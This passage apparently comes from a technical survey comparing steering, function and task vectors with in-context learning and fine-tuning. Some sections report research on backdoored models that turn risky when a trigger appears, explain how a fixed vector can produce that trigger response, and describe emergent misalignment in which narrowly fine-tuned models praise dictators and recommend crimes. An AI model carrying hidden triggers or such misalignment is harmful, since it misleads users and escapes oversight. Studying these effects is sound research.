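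Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. Their prompt with examples ended in a dummy query, so the vector couldn't contain the answer to the real one. They used development data to pick the layer. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. Without the examples or the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

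Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build their vector from attention heads, because heads are what moves information from the examples to the last token. For each head, they average its output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they keep the ten with the largest average rise across tasks. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

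$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j^{\,t},$$

where 𝒜 is the set of chosen heads. They add v_t to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model.

With no examples in the prompt, adding this vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding the average of the whole activation gave only 9.5% in GPT-J, so selecting the heads matters. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of ICL's success the vector keeps.

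A function vector also works in text that looks very different from the examples. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it. We don't know whether putting a list of antonym examples before the same prompt would have that effect, so this result doesn't establish a match at level 3. The vectors also depend on the format of the examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same concept are nearly at right angles.

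### Training the vector instead

Extraction looks less reliable in later tests. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks, four of them ordinary text classification. Average accuracy was 37.8% with Hendel and colleagues' method and 37.3% with function vectors, compared with just under 80% with examples in the prompt. Part of the gap may come from using the same layer for every task.

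They also trained a vector by gradient descent on the correct answers, with the weights frozen, and it reached 83.5%. So a good vector can exist even when extraction doesn't find one. But a vector that does better than the examples isn't reproducing their effect, and making it requires labeled data and training.

On SST-2, a trained vector in the first layer reached 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a rank-one LoRA update in that layer. Developers normally use much larger LoRA updates, so the comparison doesn't show that one vector can replace ordinary fine-tuning.

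### The rank-one limit

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an inserted vector acts like a single example. In linear attention, as we saw, examples act on a query through a sum of products yᵢxᵢᵀ, one for each example. If the vector combines the examples into one input x̄ and one target ȳ, only one product is left:

$$W = \bar y\, \bar x^\top.$$

This matrix has rank one, which rules out some tasks. Suppose a task sends x to y and also sends y back to x, as switching a letter between lowercase and uppercase does. Write W as uaᵀ, with x and y both nonzero. Then

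$$y = Wx = u\,(a \cdot x), \qquad x = Wy = u\,(a \cdot y).$$

Both x and y are multiples of u, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives Wy = cWx, which means x = cy = c²x. So c is 1 or −1, and y equals x or −x. In both cases a rank-one map exists, namely ±xxᵀ/‖x‖².

The paper tested the prediction on Llama 7B with ten examples. It combined ordinary tasks with their inverses, so one prompt might contain "a → A, B → b". The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

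| Task | ICL, forward | Vector, forward | ICL, reverse | Vector, reverse | ICL, both mixed | Vector, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English to Spanish | 92 | 88 | 89 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| Present to gerund | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |

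On letters, the model with the vector produced the right letter but couldn't tell which case to use. ICL also got worse on several mixed tasks, so the vector is not responsible for the whole drop in accuracy. The model with the vector kept 51% to 67% of ICL's accuracy on the eight mixed tasks of this kind, and at least 69% on each direction alone.

The vector did much better on copying a letter (98%, versus 100% for ICL) and on antonyms (73%, versus 83%). Copying is the case y = x. The paper treats antonyms as the case y = −x, though nothing guarantees that a model's activations for "happy" and "sad" are exact opposites. The model may instead have learned antonyms in both directions as one task during pretraining.

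The experiment shows a real weakness, but the rank-one argument explains it only loosely. All outputs of a rank-one map lie on one line, so it can't translate even two words if their translations point in different directions. Taken literally, the argument would rule out one-way translation, but the vector does that well, so the language model's other layers must be doing much of the translation.

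The limit also disappears if the model can add its input back to the result, as a residual connection does. For example, let x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1), u = (−1, 1) and a = (1, −1). Then x + u(a·x) = (0, 1) = y, and y + u(a·y) = (1, 0) = x. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* states the conjecture more loosely, as the claim that a task vector encodes one representative example.

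Lack of space in the vector is an unlikely explanation, because in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), one trained vector made Llama 3.1 8B perform up to nine tasks on an input with no measurable loss.

### Using several vectors

If one vector acts like one example, several vectors might do more. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested this by inserting a different vector at every arrow of a prompt with one to four examples. On the mixed tasks, this raised Llama 13B's accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over a single vector. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy was 72.5% with a vector at every arrow, 70.4% with one vector and 67.2% with no vector. The method still needs examples in the prompt.

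Inserting more vectors can reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues inserted vectors at the last five tokens instead of one, accuracy fell from 37.8% to 18.0% for vectors extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method, but rose from 83.5% to 86.4% for trained vectors. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) find evidence that a model's information about a task is spread over several vectors.

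Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, go further and let the change depend on the input. They start from an exact identity for one attention head,

$$u = w\,u' + b,$$

where u is the head's output with examples in the prompt, u′ is its output when it ignores them, w is the share of attention that stays on the other tokens, and b is what the head takes from the examples. This is the formula for a prefix from earlier, with the examples in the prefix's place. Both w and b vary with the query. Xiong and colleagues average them over up to 32 queries, then apply the averages in every layer when the model runs without examples. The shift (w − 1)u′ + b still depends on the input through u′.

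The table gives their accuracies for Qwen3 8B, in percent. Reverse and Deduplicate are tasks on sequences.

| Method | Translation | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 68.8 | 67.2 | 76.6 | 90.8 |
| Averaged w and b | 67.2 | 60.2 | 65.6 | 78.6 |
| Function vector | 36.7 | 21.1 | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| Activation task vector | 49.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 73.7 |
| No examples | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.8 |

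Reversing a sequence sends x to y and y back to x, so the result on Reverse is some evidence that a richer intervention can overcome the limit. However, much of the advantage seems to come from intervening in more places. In Qwen3 4B, restricting the method to the fixed words of the prompt template cut accuracy on Reverse from 39.1% to 7.8%.

Xiong and colleagues also tried shifts alone, without scaling by w, and accuracy fell to zero on all five lexical and algorithmic tasks. They conclude that an additive shift is not enough. But a single activation task vector reached 92.2% on the uppercase task in the same model, so the failure may come from adding average shifts in every head and layer at once.

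Applying the averaged w and b at any one token is equivalent to giving the attention layer a new output matrix and bias. Because w and b differ between tokens, no single weight edit reproduces the whole intervention.

Two trained vectors may be enough to replace the examples. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) add one vector to the embeddings of the final prompt token and the cue before the answer, and another to most of the remaining prompt. A vector added at the input acts through every block. It can also change how the prompt's own tokens divide attention among themselves, which a prefix can't do within a layer. Ding and colleagues report higher accuracy with the two vectors than with 15 examples on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks.

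On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, their vectors brought a LLaVA model to 76.1% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for eight examples in the prompt and 74.7% for LoRA. The two vectors contain about 8,000 numbers, while the LoRA update contains 19.7 million. For accuracy on this task, the vectors could replace LoRA training, though they needed 1,000 training samples of their own. They also scored 7.5 points higher than the eight examples, so they don't reproduce what the examples do.

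### Comparing probabilities instead of accuracy

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose judging a vector by how closely the resulting probabilities match those from ICL. For a prompt with examples Z, they average the KL divergence over queries x:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{ICL}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

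This is a level 2 test, and it doesn't require correct answers. In the experiments, lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in magnitude.

However, the divergence can be zero even when the outputs differ greatly, because Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the task's labels, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose ICL gives "positive" 0.6 and "negative" 0.3, while the vector gives them 0.02 and 0.01. After rescaling, both pairs are 2/3 and 1/3, so the divergence is zero, even though the model with the vector would almost always write something other than these labels.

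They then fitted three kinds of change to the difference between the final activations with and without examples. The table gives averages over eight classification tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 82.7% with ICL and 63.5% without examples.

| Change to the final activation h | Accuracy (%) | Divergence from ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | 55.7 | 0.694 |
| Add a linear function of h | 75.2 | 0.147 |
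| Add the output of a two-layer network | 77.7 | 0.132 |

Kwon and colleagues take the first row as confirmation that the vector has to depend on the query. This is true at the final activation, where a fixed vector adds a fixed amount to each label's score regardless of the input, so it can only favor some labels over others. The row is weaker evidence about earlier layers, because the layers that follow can turn a fixed vector into an effect that depends on the input. Hendel and colleagues' method, which inserts its vector at a chosen layer, reached 70.8% on the same tasks.

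The linear version is also exactly a weight change. If U is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, then

$$U(h + Mh) = U(I + M)\,h,$$

so replacing U with U(I + M) gives the same scores. For these one-token answers, the method therefore amounts to refitting the model's last matrix by regression.

### Adding and subtracting weight changes

A weight task vector, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀, has a simpler relation to training. Adding it to the pretrained weights θ₀ gives back the fine-tuned model exactly, so it meets all four levels of match but saves no training. The interesting question is whether several of them can be combined:

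$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2.$$

Ilharco and colleagues added vectors for several image classification tasks and got one model that could do them all. They also fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, which made the model's output less toxic.

Adding weight task vectors is simple to explain when training is very short. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that after one epoch of gradient descent, the weight task vector is the negative gradient of the task's loss, times the learning rate, so the sum of two such vectors is one step of training on both tasks together. With more epochs, the match is approximate, and the error grows with the square of the learning rate.

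For example, suppose a model has one weight w, which starts at 0, and two tasks with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)². With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on each task gives τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 0.3. Their sum is 0.4, and one joint step gives the same result. After two steps, the sum is 0.76, while joint training gives 0.72. When training is run to the end, the sum is 4, while joint training gives 2. Setting both α's to ½ removes the error in this last case.

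This model is linear in its weight, yet simple addition overshoots. In a linearized model, the output changes from two weight task vectors do add up exactly, but that isn't enough. The second vector also has to leave the first task's inputs alone:

$$\nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \tau_2 = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of task 1},$$

and the same has to hold with the tasks exchanged. If training starts from θ₀, τ₂ is a sum of gradients at the second task's inputs, so the condition holds when the NTK between the two tasks' inputs is zero. For example, if the output is w·x and the tasks use the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each task changes a different weight and the sum does both tasks correctly.

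Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call a more general form of this property weight disentanglement. It requires each vector to change the model's output only on its own task's inputs, whether or not the model is linear. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Combinations of ordinary weight task vectors worked less well in the linearized model than in the real network, so linearity does not fully explain why addition works. When they fine-tuned the linearized model from the start, the tasks interfered less and the combined model did better, but linearized fine-tuning tends to be less accurate on each task alone.

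### What this implies for adding activation vectors

Disentanglement is harder to achieve with activation vectors than with weight updates. A rank-one weight update uaᵀ has no effect on an input x when a·x = 0, so training can find an update that doesn't affect another task's inputs. A fixed vector changes the activation for every input, and only later layers can keep that change from affecting the output. The interference can be strong. When Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of the past tense but inserted the vector for the gerund, the model produced the gerund 95% of the time.

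A vector that acts on every input is an advantage when two changes should apply at once. Yang and colleagues trained one vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine words into feminine ones. With the sum of the two vectors, the model turned "actor" into "actrice" and did better on such words than with examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues also found that adding function vectors together works to some extent.

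Yang and colleagues offer a possible reason. They fitted a matrix that predicts how a vector inserted at one layer changes the final activation, and used it to construct a new vector. At most layers, the new vector gave about the same accuracy as the original. This suggests that the later layers respond nearly linearly to the insertion, so the effects of two vectors would roughly add. But they tested this on a sentiment task with only two labels, where accuracy can be similar even when the probabilities are far off.

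Nonlinear layers can still make the combined effect of several vectors differ from the sum of their separate effects. This may be one reason Kunda and colleagues' style vectors combined less well than the LoRA updates they came from.

Combining known task vectors also limits which new tasks a model can perform. Weighted averages of K task vectors fill at most K − 1 dimensions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that if the correct predictions for new tasks vary in many more dimensions than that, a model whose predictions depend smoothly on its activations can't represent them all using these averages.

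## When does fine-tuning amount to adding one vector?

Some fine-tuning runs push a model's activations in nearly the same direction on every input. A steering vector can then reproduce much of the training's effect, even on questions unlike the training data. The clearest cases come from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model answers unrelated questions using facts that its training data implied but the prompt doesn't contain. For example, a model trained only on distances between "City 12345" and other cities may then be able to say that City 12345 is Tokyo.

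In the study of safe and risky choices described earlier, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks of this kind.

| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behavior | choices between a risky and a safe option, always of the same kind | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? |
| Risk backdoor | risky choices when a trigger is in the prompt, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |
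| Locations | distances and directions between "City 12345" and known cities | Can the model name the city and answer other questions about it? |
| Functions | inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name | Can the model describe the function in words and code? |

### One layer and one direction

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA updates on either the MLPs in every layer or only the MLP output matrix in a single layer. For risky and safe behavior, training a single layer between about 20 and 30 worked as well as training every layer. For locations and functions, the all-layer update almost completely failed the test. Updating only layer 2 let the model describe the function 3x + 2, and updating only layer 15 had some success with Tokyo. They suggest that training one layer avoids overfitting.

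On locations and functions, a vector that passes the test matches the best single-layer update, but it is a poor stand-in for the all-layer update, which doesn't generalize.

A rank-64 update could do much more than add one vector, because it is a sum of 64 rank-one updates. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each rank-one update as conditional steering, since the input determines how strongly the update pushes along its own direction. Each token could therefore receive its own mixture of the 64 directions.

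Wang and colleagues recorded what the single-layer updates added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. They did this for every task except the backdoor. In each task they tested, nearly all pairs of additions had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the update used essentially one of the 64 directions available to it.

The measurement shows only that the trained update behaves like a rank-one update. This is not yet a steering vector, because the update's strength and sign can still vary with the input.

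A better test is to fix the strength and see how much worse the results get. Wang and colleagues took the additions at 20 tokens and extracted their common direction, either by finding the first principal component (the direction along which they vary most) or by scaling each to length 1 and averaging. They set the vector's length to the average size of the additions along that direction. On 3x + 2, the extracted vectors came close to LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well. The varying strength may therefore matter, but the fixed length may also have been off, since 20 tokens give only a rough estimate of it.

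Some of the extracted vectors are easy to interpret. When the researchers multiplied the layer 22 vector for safe behavior by the matrix that produces token scores, the highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese words for "reduce". The Tokyo vector gave meaningless fragments such as "teger", so a vector can work without being interpretable this way.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on other behaviors and larger models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to write insecure code and others to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a target word. They then asked each model about its own behavior. The table gives the share of answers that a grader classed as self-aware.

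| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one LoRA in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-one LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-one update to the MLP's output matrix always adds the same direction, so the third row tests only whether a constant strength is enough. Using a constant strength loses between 0 and 9 percentage points. The gap between one layer and all layers on the word game is larger. These results concern only the models' reports about themselves. A model trained on insecure code may also change in other ways, which the next section covers.

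### Many vectors for one behavior

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors from scratch by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. For the risk tasks, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer. For locations and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the codename. Neither method is equivalent to adding a bias, which would apply at every token. The trained vectors did as well as LoRA or better on every test except the backdoor one.

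More than one vector can work for a city such as Tokyo or London. For London, one can subtract the activation for "City 12345" from the average activation for "London" in many sentences. Adding this difference also works well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with such differences. For functions, a trained vector was no closer to the difference for its own function than to those for other functions. Training again with different random seeds also gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions.

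One possible explanation is that later layers respond to only a few directions. If they respond only to a vector's first entry, for example, then (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.04. Entries that make no difference on the tested questions could still matter on other inputs or after more training, so two vectors that match at level 3 on one test might behave differently at level 4.

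The variation between seeds also weakens an argument by Bozoukov and colleagues. They concluded that a model represents self-awareness separately for each domain because vectors from the risky-choice and insecure-code tasks had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. But vectors from two runs on a single task can differ about as much. Their transfer test supports this conclusion better. Vectors for risky choices scored only 0.18 to 0.22 on the questions about insecure code, and vectors for insecure code scored about 0.1 on the questions about risk.

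### How a constant vector can respond to a trigger

Adding a fixed vector worked even for the backdoor task, where the model has to choose the risky option when the trigger is present and the safe one when it is absent. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token in both cases, and accuracy on new examples of the training task was close to 100%.

Their proposed explanation is that the vector changes where the last token's attention goes. As we saw earlier, adding v to a token changes its attention score for token j by W_qv·k_j, plus terms that don't affect the softmax. Suppose the prompt has ten tokens with equal scores, so that each receives 10% of the attention. If one is the trigger and v raises its score by 5, its share becomes

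$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} \approx 0.94.$$

If no token has a matching key, the attention shares stay as they were. If the value vector at the trigger points toward risk, the last token receives a strong push toward risk when the trigger is present and none when it isn't. The added vector can be constant because the condition is in the attention layer, which the base model already has.

To test this, the researchers ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those from the unsteered one. Doing this in all layers stopped the trigger from working. This shows that the trigger needs the change in the queries to work, but not that its value vectors point toward risk. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

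Vectors that work by redirecting attention may be unusual. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors controlling refusal work mostly through the value and output matrices. Freezing all the attention scores during steering reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families. The backdoor vector needs the scores to change because its effect has to depend on what else is in the prompt.

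When asked about the backdoor in the out-of-distribution test, the models with LoRA and with the vector both did worse than the original model. The vector thus matched LoRA both where the training succeeded and where it failed. Because LoRA failed too, the test leaves open whether some out-of-context reasoning needs more than a vector. Showing that it does would require a case where LoRA generalizes and a vector doesn't. The result also doesn't mean that a vector can imitate every trigger-dependent behavior.

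### Training vectors to reason

Sinii and colleagues came close to full fine-tuning on GSM8K with bias-only training, even though a math solution may take hundreds of words and a self-description takes only one. They also compared the two methods on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and tested how well training on each dataset carried over to the other. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

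| Trained on → tested on | Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH → MATH | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| MATH → MATH | Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| MATH → MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| MATH → MATH | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| GSM8K → MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 16.9 | 22.8 | 19.3 |
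| MATH → GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 52.1 | 45.2 | 52.5 |

In the last row, LoRA closes the gap that the vectors leave. It closes most of the gap on MATH for the Qwen math model and less than half for Llama 3.1 8B, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes the gap. Where the vectors outperform full fine-tuning, as in the first row, they are not a close match for the trained model either.

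The gaps also depend on the training setup. On the *Think small* poster, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues report averages over six math benchmarks after training on a different dataset. The vectors reached 33.9% on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model and full fine-tuning reached 33.6%, so the gap had disappeared. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors reached 9.1% and full fine-tuning 11.5%. The claim in the published version's abstract that vectors match fully trained models is therefore fair for most of these models but not all.

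An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so the untrained models' very low scores may partly reflect correct answers in the wrong format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format, which a vector can easily change.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, supports this suspicion. The team trained a vector in one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy was 14.3% for the untrained model, 43.8% after full fine-tuning, 42.9% with a vector in every layer and 40.1% with the best single vector. A vector in the last layer alone reached 29.4%, and it mostly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points.

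These scores come from sampling, where the model sometimes picks unlikely tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, the untrained model scores 24.8%, and adding "To" brings it to about 35%. Choosing tokens differently and adding one word therefore produces much of the gain from reinforcement learning without changing the weights. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the last-layer vector favored "Step" instead, and its effect was weaker.

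By the time the effect of a vector in an earlier layer reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that later layer, so earlier vectors don't simply produce the later one in advance. The researchers also trained a new vector at each of layers 14 and 15, requiring it to be at right angles to the original vector for that layer, and neither did as well as the original. Successful vectors for this task may therefore need to share at least part of their direction.

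Moving vectors between related models gives a partial test at level 4, since instruction tuning is a form of further training. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Moving vectors from the instruction-tuned version to the base version gave 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the general instruction-tuned Qwen model worse. We would need to run the same test on the weight task vectors from full fine-tuning to know whether they survive better.

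### How small can the change be?

If a skill is already in the model, training should need to add very little information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little with a weight update called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top.$$

U, Σ and V come from the original weight matrix's main directions, and the matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. Training sets only the numbers vᵢ, which many weight matrices can share.

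Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Another evaluation in the same paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%, so some of the gain probably comes from format here too. The results on harder problems are more convincing. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to contain a method for solving competition problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the pretrained weights. The same argument doesn't apply to the steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained in Llama 3.1 8B. Their 131,072 numbers take up about 262 kilobytes at the same precision, enough for a good deal of new information. Their small share of the model's parameters therefore doesn't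 show that they only bring out skills the model already had.

The training method matters too. With supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, training 13 parameters gave 83% accuracy on GSM8K and training 120 gave 84%, whereas reinforcement learning with 120 gave 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution has to learn its incidental details too, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A single vector may have worked for the supervised tasks of Wang and colleagues because every example required the same simple trait.

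A small weight update is also not necessarily replaceable by a vector. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-one LoRA recovered 73–90% of full fine-tuning's performance in Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, but steering with the update's directions gave inconclusive results. The additions had visible effects only when they were more than 50 times the size of normal activations, and the model then kept backtracking with words like "Wait". A constant vector may fail here because its strength doesn't vary as the update's does.

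### What fine-tuning leaves behind on unrelated text

If training adds nearly the same vector everywhere, the vector should show up even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, some by them and some by other researchers. Some models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad advice, some played a word-guessing game, and one had been trained to express a love of cats.

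For each model, the base model's activations were subtracted from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and the differences were averaged at each position. Inserting each average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, a technique called Patchscope, produced tokens related to the fine-tuning. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training data. Adding the average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

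The researchers then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. When it could ask the models five questions, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent did less well on details, and only 30% of its descriptions received one of the two highest grades, compared with 1% for the agent without the differences. For models trained on false facts, those grades required specific facts as well as the topic. A constant shift may therefore encode the subject of the training better than its details.

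To find out whether the shift did anything useful, Minder and colleagues removed it from the fine-tuned model. With v for the average difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation h_FT with

$$h_{\text{FT}} - v\,(v \cdot h_{\text{FT}}) + v\,(v \cdot h_{\text{base}}),$$

which restores the base model's value along v and leaves everything else alone. In all three models they tested, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary web text, they improved in the Qwen and Llama models, while the result for Gemma was unclear. So the shift helped on the training data and did some harm elsewhere, as one would expect from overfitting.

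Minder and colleagues attribute this to the uniformity of the data. If every training example is about baking, a constant bias toward baking lowers the model's loss, and no example penalizes it. Adding just one web text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. Mixing in web text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

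A constant shift is therefore partly a product of narrow data. The risky-choice data are also narrow, since every example rewards the same trait. Such experiments are a poor guide to broad training, where a single vector is much less likely to be enough. The diagnostic is also limited as evidence that a vector can replace training, because Minder and colleagues added the differences to models that were already fine-tuned. They did not test whether a vector could turn the base model into the trained one.

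### Do vectors only amplify what is already there?

Wang and colleagues propose that the base model already represents the concept, such as risk or Tokyo, and already has circuits that use it in many contexts. In their account, LoRA and vector training both activate that representation, and the existing circuits then apply it. This would explain why one vector can affect answers to questions that were not in the training data. Sinii and colleagues apply a similar idea to reasoning, but their argument is partly circular. They adopt the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features, then take the vectors' success as evidence that the skill already existed. That assumption need not hold, because constant shifts before a nonlinear layer can in principle create new functions, as the theorem on biases in wide random networks showed.

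Two experiments by independent researchers show how hard it is to find a clear counterexample to the hypothesis. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes one of them, which trained one vector per layer on a frozen Qwen3-4B-Base. The model then behaved like an assistant, ended its turns properly and consistently called itself an AI. This result is easy to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a recent base model has probably seen many conversations with assistants in pretraining.

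*trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports a second case, in which steering vectors were trained to make Qwen3-8B answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. The vectors had about 295,000 parameters, compared with 175 million for the LoRA update they replaced, and worked far better than their author expected. This case is harder to explain because pretraining contains no such task. But Patchscope can extract some words from an inserted activation without any training, so part of this skill may already exist in the model too.

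A proper test needs a skill that the base model lacks but can learn through training. The counting task of Petrov and colleagues comes close, since the model learned it with LoRA but not with a prefix of the same size. But a prefix isn't a steering vector, and failure alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill or had it but the method couldn't activate it.

A better experiment would use an artificial language like those of Ghosh and colleagues, which every model they tried could learn by fine-tuning. One could train vectors and LoRA on strings from this language in two copies of a base model. The first copy would know nothing of the language. The second would already have learned to follow its rules, but only after a special label, which the new training strings would omit. If vectors only amplify what a model already represents, the results should be as follows.

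| Method | Copy that has never seen the language | Copy that knows the language but needs the label |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | learns the rules | learns the rules |
| Vectors | fail | learn the rules |

If the vectors succeeded in the first copy, that would count against the hypothesis. If they failed in both copies, the cause would more likely be the limits of vectors than a missing representation.

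Success in the first copy might not mean that the vector created a new skill, because a new language may reuse patterns the model already knows, such as repetition. Measuring how much the model had to learn would help, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to do this. It adds up the model's loss on each example just before training on it, then subtracts the final model's total loss on the same data. The difference estimates how many bits of useful information the training put into the parameters. Teaching a new skill should take more bits than drawing out an existing one. If a vector succeeded on a task where this number was large, that would be much stronger evidence that vectors can create new skills.

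## Does steering reproduce the broad misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning?

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the code alone doesn't cause the misalignment, and what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

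The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

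The broad misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, when the models had nearly finished learning the coding task.

Emergent misalignment is by definition misalignment on questions unlike the training data, so a steering vector that reproduced it would have to match fine-tuning at level 3.

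### A common direction in different fine-tuned models

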